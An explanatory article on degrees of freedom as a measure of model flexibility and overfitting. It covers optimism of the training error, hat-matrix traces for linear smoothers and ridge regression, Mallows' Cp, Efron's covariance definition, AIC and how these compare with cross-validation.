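# Degrees of freedom as a measure of flexibility and overfitting in machine-learning models

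## Training error, test error and the problem of counting parameters

The degrees of freedom of a statistical model measure its flexibility, meaning how readily its predictions follow whatever data it is fitted to. In linear regression, where the idea began, they are the number of estimated coefficients. Statisticians later extended the idea to methods with no obvious coefficients to count, mainly to deal with overfitting. A flexible model can match its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly, because part of what it has matched is noise. Degrees of freedom measure how much of the apparent accuracy on the training data will, on average, fail to carry over to new data.

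### The regression model

The usual setting is regression, the prediction of a number from other information. An analyst has n training points. Each point pairs an input xᵢ (a list of measurements, say the floor area and age of a flat) with a label yᵢ (the number to predict, say the rent). The model for the labels is

yᵢ = μ(xᵢ) + εᵢ,  i = 1, …, n.

Here μ(x) is the true mean, the average label among all cases with input x, and εᵢ is noise, the part of the label that the input does not determine. The noise terms have mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent of each other and of the inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, warn that this last assumption rules out data in which labels scatter more widely at some inputs than at others. Rents, for example, probably vary more among large flats than among small ones. Most formulas treat σ² as known,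 but in practice the analyst must estimate it. Even a predictor that always returned μ(x) would have an average squared error of σ².

A model has p parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. In linear regression, these are the p coefficients that multiply the p input variables. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions.

A fitting procedure is the whole recipe that turns training data into predictions. Least squares is one such recipe. If the analyst first tries out twenty variables and keeps the best three, or stops training a neural network when its results look good, those steps belong to the procedure too. Write ŷ(x) for the prediction that results at input x. The training error is then the average squared miss on the training points themselves:

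training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ))².

Polynomials show why a low training error can mislead. Suppose the true relationship is a sloping straight line and the analyst has ten noisy points along it. A polynomial of degree 0 is a flat line, which underfits because it misses the slope. Degree 1 has the right shape. Each higher degree includes the lower ones as special cases, so the training error can only fall or stay level as the degree rises. At degree 9, the polynomial has ten coefficients for ten points, so it passes through every point and the training error is zero. Because it fits the noise in every label, the curve swings between the points, and new observations can fall far from it. A model overfits when it follows the noise in the training labels closely enough to do worse on new data.

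One remedy is to forbid the high powers. Another is to allow them at a price, and the general name for this is regularisation. Ridge regression, the standard example, chooses the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where λ ≥ 0 sets the price. At λ = 0 this is least squares, and as λ grows the coefficients shrink towards zero. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, tried a variant in which the price rises with the power of x. He fitted second-order, fifteenth-order and penalised fifteenth-order polynomials to data from three different functions, at a range of sample sizes. Over 100 repeated fits, the penalised polynomial predicted as well as or better than the others on every function and at every sample size. It has exactly as many coefficients as the unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to read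 flexibility off the value of p.

### Fixed-input error and new-input error

"Fresh data" can mean two things, and much of the theory turns on which one a statistician has in mind.

| | Fixed-input error | New-input error |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ again | a fresh input x₀ from the same source |
| Test labels | fresh labels yᵢ* at those inputs | a fresh label y₀ at x₀ |
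| Formula | E[(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ* − ŷ(xᵢ))²] | E[(y₀ − ŷ(x₀))²] |
| Other names | fixed-X or in-sample error | random-X or out-of-sample error |

E stands for the average over all the random draws. In the example of the flats, fixed-input error is measured on new rents for flats of exactly the same sizes and ages as those in the training set, while new-input error is measured on whatever flats come on the market next. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, treats fixed-input error as a thought experiment in which the inputs stay the same and only the noise changes.

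Older statistics mostly studied fixed-input error, for decent reasons. In a designed experiment, the researcher chooses the inputs, such as doses or temperatures, and can choose the same ones again. Rosset and Tibshirani point out that the randomness of future inputs plays no role when the aim is to estimate the coefficients. Fixed-input error is also easier to estimate. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) ran 20 small simulations with 20 data points each and compared six estimators. The one he recommended, which goes back to the statistician Colin Mallows, had a mean squared error of 0.35 as an estimate of fixed-input error. As estimates of new-input error, all six had mean squared errors of at least 1.33. Efron took this as a pragmatic argument for the fixed-input view when comparing models, though he called the evidence far from overwhelming.

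A machine-learning model such as a spam filter or a rent predictor has to handle new cases, and its inputs are usually observed rather than set by an experimenter. Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, give the example of a teacher who asks a class of freshmen 40 questions and then predicts the answer to the first from the other 39. Next year's students will be different and give different answers, so error on new inputs is the realistic measure. Fixed-input error is still the right measure when the training inputs recur.

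Fixed-input and new-input error can differ greatly when data are scarce. Breiman and Spector simulated least squares with 40 variables, 60 cases and σ² = 1, and measured the total error over the 60 cases after subtracting the noise. At fixed inputs this total is about 40, one unit per coefficient. At new inputs it was about 120 when the input variables followed a normal distribution, and more than 300 when they followed a skewed distribution that produced a few extreme cases. With 160 cases the skewed figure dropped to just under 100. The gap closes as n grows, and Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the two errors behave much alike for smooth relationships with few variables and plenty of data. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that new-input error is never smaller than fixed-input error for least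 squares, but heavy ridge regularisation can reverse the order.

### Optimism

Training error is usually too low, and Efron's explanation is short: the analyst uses the same data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it. Optimism is the size of the shortfall,

optimism = expected test error − expected training error.

Optimism is the test error minus the training error. The training error is the same whether the test error is fixed-input error or new-input error, so new-input optimism exceeds fixed-input optimism by the difference between the two test errors.

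At one extreme, a procedure that ignores the labels and predicts 7 for every case has zero fixed-input optimism, however bad its predictions, because its expected error is the same on fresh labels at the same inputs as on the training labels. At the other, a procedure that memorises each training label and returns it as its prediction has zero training error. The memorised label and a fresh label at the same input have independent noise, each with variance σ², so the procedure's fixed-input error and its fixed-input optimism are both 2σ².

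Least squares falls in between. If the model contains the truth, the expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n) and the fixed-input error is σ²(1 + p/n). For the ten points along a straight line, in units of σ², this gives:

| Degree of polynomial | Parameters p | Expected training error | Fixed-input error | Fixed-input optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
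| 6 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each unnecessary coefficient lowers the training error by σ²/10 and raises the fixed-input error by the same amount, but the analyst sees only the drop in training error.

With real data, the optimism of the training error depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of points. Efron took a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts and fitted a two-parameter model that predicts success or failure from the distance of the kick. It got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, an error rate of 0.310, and Efron estimated the optimism of that figure at only 0.012. (The error here is the share of wrong predictions, not a squared difference, but the logic is the same.) He then refitted the same two-parameter model to a random 20 of the kicks. It got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066, more than five times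 as high.

### Counting parameters

The polynomial table makes p look like the natural measure of flexibility, and it was the first that statisticians used. In linear regression, every coefficient adds 2σ²/n to the fixed-input optimism, regardless of its variable. Mallows therefore proposed in 1973 to add 2σ²p/n to the training error of each candidate model, which gives an unbiased estimate of its fixed-input error, and to keep the model with the smallest total. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013) explain in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* that p was so convenient because it gives the number of free coefficients, the total variance of the fitted values (σ²p) and the penalty that corrects the training error.

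Outside plain least squares, the parameter count no longer fills all these roles. Some procedures have no coefficients to count. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, predicts by averaging the labels of the k closest training points. When a model does have coefficients, their number can overstate or understate its flexibility.

The parameter count is too high when the procedure shrinks its coefficients. If we halve the least-squares estimate in a regression with a single coefficient, every prediction responds half as strongly to the labels, the fixed-input optimism falls by half, and the procedure in effect uses half a parameter. Ridge regression does something similar to all its coefficients at once, to different extents. *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015) states that ridge regression uses fewer than p degrees of freedom for any λ > 0, although it keeps all p coefficients.

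When the procedure uses the labels to decide which variables to include, the number of fitted coefficients understates the model's flexibility. Suppose an analyst has 40 candidate variables and keeps the five that together fit the labels best. The final equation has five coefficients, but the choice of variables depends partly on noise, because a useless variable that happens to line up with the noise is more likely to be selected. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) examines how many effective parameters the search through candidate models adds. Statistical packages reported the usual figures of merit for equations found by such searches, a practice Breiman called a "quiet scandal". Janson and colleagues show that picking the better of two one-variable models can use more than two degrees of freedom, which is more than fitting both variables would use.

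The symbol df denotes the number that replaces the parameter count p for models where p is a poor measure of flexibility. Without a qualifier, df always means the classical version, which Efron's work relates to fixed-input optimism through the covariance between each label and its own prediction.

### Interpolation and double descent

A model interpolates when its predictions at the training inputs exactly equal the training labels, including their noise, so its training error is zero. The degree-9 polynomial through ten points interpolates, as do many large neural networks. Writers often call this "overfitting", but Curth (2024) objects in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that the word implies poor predictions, whereas some interpolating models predict well at new inputs.

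In double descent, as the number of parameters grows, error on new inputs falls, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the point at which the model can first fit the training data exactly) and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the curve under that name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, using the number of parameters to measure capacity. Double descent also occurs without neural networks. Patil and colleagues produce it with least squares on 100 training points by varying the number of parameters from 1 to 300 and choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients when many fit equally well. Their best-predicting model has more parameters than data points.

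## Degrees of freedom in linear regression and linear smoothers

The parameter count p is also a count of dimensions, and "degrees of freedom" originally meant the number of dimensions in which a random vector can vary. Three numbers that can take any values vary in three dimensions. If they must add up to zero, the first two determine the third, so they vary in only two.

### Projection and the hat matrix

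In linear regression, the n labels form a list y, which can be treated as a single point in n-dimensional space. The inputs form a table X with n rows and p columns, and each choice of coefficients β gives a list of predictions Xβ. If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, the possible predictions form a p-dimensional subspace. Least squares picks the point ŷ in this subspace closest to y, which is the projection of y onto it. The residuals y − ŷ are perpendicular to the subspace, so they can vary only in the other n − p dimensions. For a straight line fitted to ten points, the predictions can vary in two dimensions and the residuals in eight.

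The noise has variance σ² in each of the n dimensions. If the model contains the true regression function, the residuals consist only of the noise in the n − p dimensions outside the fit, so the residual sum of squares (RSS) has expected value σ²(n − p). The expected training error is therefore σ²(1 − p/n), and the usual estimate of the noise variance is RSS/(n − p). This estimate fails at p = n, because the model fits every label exactly and all the residuals are zero.

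Janson and colleagues call p the model degrees of freedom and n − p the residual degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) warns that the phrase has two meanings. In hypothesis testing it refers to the distribution of a test statistic, such as a t-distribution, while in model selection it means the effective number of parameters. The second meaning is the relevant one for overfitting.

The algebra of the projection gives a second way to arrive at p. The least-squares predictions are

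ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix and ⁻¹ marks its inverse. H is the hat matrix, which puts the hat on y. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the weight of label j in prediction i, so a diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the weight of a point's own label in its own prediction. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since tr(AB) = tr(BA), University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* gets the trace of H in one line:

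tr(H) = tr(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(I) = p,

where I is the identity matrix with p rows, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For a straight line through ten equally spaced points, the weight of each label in its own prediction is 0.345, 0.248, 0.176, 0.127 and 0.103 from either end to the middle. The end points have the most leverage on the line, and all ten weights add up to 2, the number of coefficients. So p is the total weight that labels have in their own predictions, and this total is defined even for a method without coefficients.

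### Linear smoothers

A linear smoother is any procedure with predictions of the form ŷ = Sy, where the hat matrix S depends on the inputs but not on the labels. For least squares, S is the matrix H. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) includes as examples running averages, kernel smoothers (averages that give nearby points more weight), smoothing splines and the least-squares line. A running median is not linear. A running average is also not strictly linear if the analyst chose its window width using the labels, because the weights then depend on the labels too.

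The degrees of freedom of a linear smoother are

df = tr(S),

which is what the general definition, based on the covariance between labels and predictions, reduces to in this case. Nobody needs a formula for S to compute it. If the software receives a label of 1 at point i and 0 at every other point, its predictions are column i of S. One run for each point gives the whole matrix.

The trace puts very different methods on one scale. Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) gives the example of kernel regression with a bandwidth of 1.5 and nearest neighbours with k = 10, which are hard to compare directly because they have different kinds of tuning parameter. Buja and colleagues compared smoothers on 128 ozone readings plotted against air pressure gradient by tuning each one to about 4 degrees of freedom, using a measure closely related to tr(S). The running average needed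 windows containing 27% of the data, while a smoother that fits a line in each window needed 45%. Equal windows would have made the comparison unfair, because a local line is more flexible than a local average.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds the penalty λ to the least-squares formula:

ŷ = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With λ fixed in advance this is a linear smoother, and the same swap inside the trace gives

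df = tr((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX).

The matrix XᵀX has p special directions, its eigenvectors, which it stretches without turning. The stretch factor e in each direction is the eigenvalue, and it is large where the inputs vary a lot. Along an eigenvector, XᵀX multiplies by e and the inverse divides by e + λ, so together they multiply by e/(e + λ). The trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and therefore

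df = Σ e/(e + λ),

with one term for each of the p eigenvalues.

Take three coefficients with eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1. The table gives the contribution of each direction at four penalties.

| Eigenvalue e | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **df** | **3** | **2.40** | **1.50** | **0.60** |

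At λ = 10 the model has three non-zero coefficients and 1.5 degrees of freedom. Ridge regression barely shrinks the coefficient along the first direction, halves the second and shrinks the third almost to zero. The inputs vary so little along the third direction that the labels give almost no information about its coefficient. An intercept, which analysts usually leave unpenalised, would add one degree of freedom.

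The effect of a given λ depends on the eigenvalues. Ten times as much similar data would raise them to 1000, 100 and 10, and the same penalty of 10 would then leave 2.40 degrees of freedom instead of 1.50. A model can also gain many parameters without gaining much flexibility. At λ = 10, a thousand extra coefficients whose eigenvalues are all 0.01 would add 1000 × 0.01/10.01, or about one degree of freedom.

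### Nearest neighbours and smoothing splines

When a k-nearest-neighbour method predicts at a training point, that point is its own closest neighbour, so its own label gets weight 1/k in the average. Summing these weights over the n training points gives df = n/k. With 100 points, k = 1 uses 100 degrees of freedom and reproduces every label, k = 5 uses 20, and k = 100 uses one and predicts the overall mean everywhere. George Mason University's *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* compares this to dividing the input space into n/k separate regions of k points each and estimating one mean per region, which makes n/k parameters. Real neighbourhoods overlap and move with the input, but df is still n/k, regardless of the number of input variables.

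If a point may not count as its own neighbour, every diagonal entry of S is zero, so df is zero for any k. The fit can still be jagged and predict poorly, but its training error has no fixed-input optimism because no label contributes to its own prediction.

A smoothing spline is a curve g that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ g″(x)² dx,

where the integral measures how much the curve bends. The solution consists of cubic pieces joined at every distinct input, so a raw count gives about as many parameters as data points. Buja and colleagues write its hat matrix as S = (I + λK)⁻¹, where K depends only on the spacing of the inputs. If K has eigenvalue κ in some direction, S has eigenvalue 1/(1 + λκ). Straight lines do not bend, so two of the κ are zero and those two directions always count in full. The other directions are wavier patterns, and the wavier the pattern, the more the penalty shrinks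 it. As λ grows from zero to infinity, df falls from n to 2. An analyst can therefore ask for a curve with 4 degrees of freedom and let the software find the λ that delivers it.

### Three traces

In least squares, several quantities all equal p. For other linear smoothers, these quantities take three different values, and Buja and colleagues give each as a possible definition of degrees of freedom.

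Prediction i is the sum of Sᵢⱼyⱼ over all j, so its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights Sᵢⱼ². Adding up over all predictions gives σ²tr(SSᵀ). The residuals are (I − S)y, and when the labels are pure noise their expected sum of squares is σ²(n − tr(2S − SSᵀ)). In a direction that a symmetric smoother multiplies by d, the three traces gain d, d² and 2d − d². For the ridge example at λ = 10 this gives:

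| Trace | What it measures | Gain per direction | Ridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| tr(SSᵀ) | Total variance of the predictions, divided by σ² | d² | 1.08 |
| tr(S) | Total weight of labels in their own predictions | d | 1.50 |
| tr(2S − SSᵀ) | Drop in expected RSS on pure noise, divided by σ² | 2d − d² | 1.92 |

A projection either leaves a direction unchanged (d = 1) or removes it (d = 0), and d, d² and 2d − d² are equal at both values. When d is strictly between 0 and 1, d² is smaller than d and 2d − d² is larger. So among symmetric smoothers with every d from 0 to 1, which include ridge regression and smoothing splines, the three traces agree only for projections.

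If a smoother is not symmetric, the three traces can be equal even when it is not a projection. Nearest neighbours is not a projection, because smoothing the predictions a second time changes them again. But each row of its hat matrix holds k weights of 1/k, whose squares add up to 1/k, so tr(SSᵀ) is n/k, the same as tr(S), and all three traces are equal. Buja and colleagues report the same for the smoother that fits a local line. This happens because each prediction in these methods is a least-squares fit within its own neighbourhood.

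Overfitting picks out tr(S). Let B be the total squared bias, the sum over the training inputs of the squared gap between the average prediction and the true mean. Then

n × fixed-input error = nσ² + B + σ²tr(SSᵀ)

n × expected training error = nσ² + B − σ²tr(2S − SSᵀ).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels B, and the two traces add up to 2tr(S), so the fixed-input optimism is 2σ²tr(S)/n. Because B cancels, this holds even for a smoother that approximates the true relationship poorly.

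Buja and colleagues suggest using tr(2S − SSᵀ) to judge whether a flexible fit improves on a simpler one, since it gives the drop in RSS to expect from noise alone. They used tr(SSᵀ) to match the ozone smoothers, but call tr(S) the logical choice if only one number is wanted, because it is the easiest to compute. SAS's *The LOESS Procedure*, the manual for a local-regression program, defines all three but gives the name "Equivalent Number of Parameters" to the variance trace, tr(SSᵀ). For a symmetric smoother that shrinks, tr(SSᵀ) would understate the optimism.

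### Mallows' Cp

Mallows used the parameter count to correct training error well before statisticians settled on these traces. He traced the idea to conversations with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963, and the C honours Daniel. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, considers an analyst who has many candidate variables and fits least squares to a subset with p coefficients. The statistic is

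Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p,

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually RSS/(n − p) from the model with all the variables. Cp estimates the total squared distance between the predictions and the true means, in units of σ². If the subset leaves out nothing important, that distance averages p, so Cp should come out near p. A much larger value means bias. Multiplying Cp by σ̂²/n and adding σ̂² gives the training error plus 2σ̂²p/n, so both versions rank the candidate models identically. (Generalised cross-validation, a later relative, needs no estimate of σ².)

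Mallows intended Cp to be plotted against p, and he advised against simply choosing the subset with the lowest value. A useless extra variable lowers RSS by about σ² and raises the penalty by 2, so Cp rises by 1 on average, but the variance of that change is about 2. Differences of a unit or two are therefore mostly noise. In a well-known data set with ten variables, 39 of the 58 subsets that earlier authors had examined passed his test of adequacy.

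He also calculated what happens when an analyst always picks the subset with the lowest value. With uncorrelated variables and plenty of data, this rule keeps every variable whose t-statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error) exceeds √2 in absolute value. A variable with no effect is kept about 16% of the time. When all the true coefficients are about 1.9 standard errors in size, the expected squared prediction error is 65% higher than if the analyst had kept every variable. The penalty 2p is correct for a subset fixed before the analyst sees the labels, but not for one picked because it had the lowest of many values.

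Mallows extended the statistic to ridge regression by replacing p with the trace, here 1 + Σ e/(e + λ) to include the intercept. Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced ridge regression to statisticians in 1970, had recommended a penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 for the same ten-variable data, but the corrected training error was lowest at a penalty nearer 0.02. Minimizing the statistic is also much safer when choosing a ridge penalty than when choosing a subset of variables. For four or more uncorrelated variables of equal scale, Mallows showed that the ridge penalty that minimizes the statistic gives a smaller expected error than full least squares, whatever the true coefficients are.

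## Degrees of freedom as covariance between labels and predictions

The trace tr(S) gives the degrees of freedom only when the hat matrix stays the same whatever the labels are. Running medians, variable searches and neural networks have no such matrix. Efron's definition covers them as well, because it uses nothing but the labels and the predictions:

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is short for ŷ(xᵢ). The covariance of two random quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means, so it is positive when they tend to be high together. To picture it here, keep the inputs fixed, draw new noise for all n labels, rerun the whole fitting procedure, and do this many times. If the prediction at a point tends to be high in the runs where its label happened to be high, the procedure is following the noise in that label. Dividing by σ² sets the scale: a point whose prediction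 moves one for one with its label counts as 1.

For a linear smoother, only the term Sᵢᵢyᵢ in prediction i is correlated with yᵢ, so the covariance between the prediction and the label is σ²Sᵢᵢ. Summing over the points and dividing by σ² gives tr(S) again.

### The optimism theorem

Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism* (2019), use the name "optimism theorem" for the link between df and overfitting:

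fixed-input error − expected training error = (2σ²/n) df.

The proof treats each training point separately. Let μᵢ be the true mean at xᵢ, yᵢ the training label, yᵢ* a fresh label at the same input, and dᵢ = ŷᵢ − μᵢ the difference between the prediction and the true mean.

1. Split the miss on the fresh label into noise and dᵢ, and square it: (yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = (yᵢ* − μᵢ)² − 2(yᵢ* − μᵢ)dᵢ + dᵢ².
2. Take averages. The first term gives σ². The middle term gives zero, because the fresh noise has mean zero and is independent of the training labels, and therefore of dᵢ. So E[(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² + E[dᵢ²].
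3. Split the miss on the training label in the same way: (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = (yᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2(yᵢ − μᵢ)dᵢ + dᵢ².
4. Take averages again. This time the middle term survives, because yᵢ helped to determine ŷᵢ. The average of (yᵢ − μᵢ)dᵢ is exactly Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), since subtracting the constant μᵢ from the prediction leaves the covariance unchanged. So E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² − 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + E[dᵢ²].
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 2. Both σ² and E[dᵢ²] cancel, which leaves 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). Averaging over the n points gives (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), which is (2σ²/n) df.

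The proof requires fresh labels that are independent of the training labels and have the same means and variances. It uses equal noise variance across points only in the final division by σ². If some labels are noisier than others, each point still has an optimism of 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), as *Cross-Validation and Cp Estimates*, a chapter by Efron and Trevor Hastie, points out, but there is no single σ² to divide by. The theorem still holds if the training labels are correlated with one another, but the shortcut df = tr(S) does not, because Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) then includes covariances between yᵢ and the other labels.

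The proof does not assume linearity, normal noise, or predictions that depend smoothly on the labels. Stein's formula, which turns the covariance into a derivative, requires both normal noise and smoothness. The proof also does not require the model to be correct, because E[dᵢ²] cancels whatever its size.

### Three test cases

A constant prediction, fixed before the analyst sees the labels, has zero covariance with anything, so df = 0.

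For least squares the covariances are σ²Hᵢᵢ, so df = tr(H) = p, whether or not the linear model is right.

An interpolating model has ŷᵢ = yᵢ at every training point, so Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) is the label variance σ² and df = n. Every interpolating model therefore has the same df, whether or not it predicts well at new inputs.

The definition also allows values outside the range from 0 to n. Zhang (2004), in *Comment*, shows that the covariance cannot be negative if each prediction never falls as its own label rises. If predictions fall as their labels rise, the training error overestimates the prediction error on average. For example, predicting 10 − yᵢ at each training point gives df = −n, though this is not a sensible procedure.

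The theorem extends Mallows' correction of the training error to any procedure with known degrees of freedom. *Cross-Validation and Cp Estimates* applies this correction to measurements of 39 supernovas with ten input variables and σ² = 1. Least squares has a training error of 0.719. The lasso, a relative of ridge regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, keeps seven variables and has a training error of 0.720. The correction for least squares is 2 × 10/39 = 0.513, so its estimated fixed-input error is 1.23. The lasso's degrees of freedom are about equal to the number of variables it keeps, so its correction is 0.359 and its estimated error is 1.08.

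### Dependence on the procedure and the data source

The covariance is an average over repeated draws of the labels, so a single fitted equation does not have degrees of freedom. Janson and colleagues therefore write df as a function of the true means, the noise variance and the fitting method. "The degrees of freedom of a cubic polynomial", for example, is shorthand for the degrees of freedom of least squares with the polynomial's degree fixed at 3 in advance.

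Efron proposed estimating the covariances with the parametric bootstrap, which treats the fitted values as the true means, adds artificial noise to them to make new labels, and reruns the procedure on those labels, repeating this a few hundred or a thousand times. The covariance between the simulated labels and predictions then estimates the real one. With 1000 repetitions on the supernova data, a lasso that always keeps seven variables had an estimated 6.85 degrees of freedom. The estimate was 7.48 when the simulated procedure also chose how many variables to keep, as an analyst normally would. Both procedures can produce the same seven-variable equation, but its training error needs a larger correction if the number of variables was chosen using the data.

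For a linear smoother the true means do not affect df, since they do not appear in tr(S). For other procedures they can matter a great deal. Take a single label with σ² = 1, and a procedure that returns the label as its prediction if it is at least 2 away from zero and predicts 0 otherwise. A formula in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* gives these values:

| True mean | df |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
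| 2 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.00 |

With a true mean of 6, the label almost always passes the cut-off and the procedure returns it unchanged. With a true mean of 2, which equals the cut-off, a slight change in the noise can move the prediction from 0 to 2. The prediction then varies more than the label does, and the procedure uses more than one degree of freedom on a single data point. An analyst who doesn't know the true mean can't know df exactly. The parametric bootstrap uses an estimate of the means instead, so its accuracy depends on how good that estimate is.

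The noise variance raises a similar difficulty. The correction is 2σ²df/n, so an exact df with a wrong σ² still gives the wrong penalty. Efron's later survey, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), has a simulated example in which a fourth-degree polynomial with five coefficients meets 20 points with a true noise variance of 2. The usual estimate, RSS/(n − p), came out at 2.65. The training error was 1.99, so the corrected figure is 2.99 with the true variance and about 3.3 with the estimated one. (The actual fixed-input error of that particular curve was 2.40.)

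The accuracy of the corrected training error also depends on which model is used to estimate σ². In a small simulation comparing estimators of fixed-input error, Efron fitted straight lines but took σ² from the residuals of three different models. The corrected training error had a mean squared error of 0.54 when σ² came from the straight line, 0.35 when it came from a quadratic, and 0.33 when it came from a fifth-degree polynomial. A model that is too simple leaves part of the true relationship in its residuals. This inflates the estimate of σ² and makes the penalty too large, which is a reason to estimate σ² from a flexible model. If that model interpolates the data, σ² has to be estimated another way, such as from repeated measurements at the same input.

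### Other losses and classification

Squared error is a poor fit for yes/no labels. Efron's 1986 paper extends the theorem to a family of losses, each built from a concave curve q, meaning one that bends downwards like an arch. Draw the tangent to the curve at the prediction ŷ. The loss is the gap between the tangent and the curve at the label y:

loss(y, ŷ) = q(ŷ) + q′(ŷ)(y − ŷ) − q(y),

where q′ is the slope of the curve. An arch lies below its tangents, so the loss is never negative.

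The theorem follows quickly. Compare the loss on a fresh label y* with the loss on the training label y, with the same prediction ŷ in both. The terms that involve only ŷ cancel, and q(y*) and q(y) have the same average. What remains is the average of q′(ŷ)(y* − y). Because y* is independent of ŷ, this equals −Cov(q′(ŷ), y). With a = −q′(ŷ)/2, the fixed-input optimism is therefore

(2/n) Σᵢ Cov(aᵢ, yᵢ).

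Efron calls an estimate of this quantity a covariance penalty when it is added to the training error. This approach works with three standard losses for labels that are 0 or 1 and predictions between 0 and 1.

| Loss | Curve q(ŷ) | a |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ŷ(1 − ŷ) | ŷ − ½ |
| Share of wrong predictions | the smaller of ŷ and 1 − ŷ | ½ if the predicted class is 1, −½ if it is 0 |
| Deviance | −2[ŷ log ŷ + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − ŷ)] | log(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)) |

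Deviance is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily.

When the loss counts wrong predictions, the covariance at point i equals μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) times the difference between the probability that the model predicts 1 there when the training label is 1 and the probability that it predicts 1 when the label is 0. For a model that memorises fair coin flips, this difference is 1 and μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) = ¼, so its optimism is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. This matches the gap between its training error, which is zero, and its error on fresh flips, which is one half.

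### Akaike's information criterion

Generalised linear models extend linear regression to yes/no outcomes, counts and other labels from exponential-family distributions, such as the normal, binomial and Poisson. Analysts usually fit them by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. Efron shows that if the loss is the matching deviance, the covariances Cov(aᵢ, yᵢ) sum to approximately p, the number of coefficients.

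The total deviance equals −2 log L plus a constant that is the same for every model, where L is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the whole set of training labels. Adding the penalty therefore means choosing the model with the smallest value of

−2 log L + 2p.

This is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It is a covariance penalty with p in place of the true sum of covariances. For normal labels with known σ², the deviance is the squared error divided by σ², the sum of covariances equals df, and AIC ranks linear regressions in the same order as Mallows' Cp.

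The approximation can be rough. Efron's 2021 survey fits a logistic regression (the generalised linear model for yes/no labels) with 17 coefficients to data on 200 transplant patients, 138 of whom developed anaemia. Efron treated the fitted probabilities as the truth and simulated 100 new sets of labels. The estimated sum of covariances averaged 23.08, with a standard error of 0.40. AIC would have counted 17 parameters, about a quarter too few.

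### Comparison with cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates prediction error without a formula for optimism, a value for σ², or a model of the noise. The analyst leaves out some points, fits the procedure to the rest, measures the error on the points left out, and repeats this until every point has been left out. Cross-validation estimates new-input error, so it should not agree exactly with a covariance penalty, which estimates fixed-input error.

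Cross-validation is much noisier than the covariance penalty, though. In his 1986 paper, Efron simulated 100 data sets with 20 points each and two classes. Logistic regression had a training error of 0.254 on average and a true error of 0.342, so the optimism was 0.088. Both methods estimated this optimism with little bias, but the cross-validation estimates had more than four times the standard deviation. The errors that the two methods target differed by only about 0.005 in this experiment, which is too little to explain the gap.

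In 2004 Efron showed how the two estimates are related, and Zhang sets out the construction. Let μ̃ᵢ be the prediction at point i after fitting the procedure to the other n − 1 points. Leave-one-out cross-validation in effect corrects the training error at point i by

(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

If we keep the other labels as they are, so that μ̃ᵢ is fixed, and replace yᵢ with random draws from a distribution centred on μ̃ᵢ, each draw gives a different correction. The average correction is approximately the covariance penalty, which is twice the covariance between label and prediction over the same draws.

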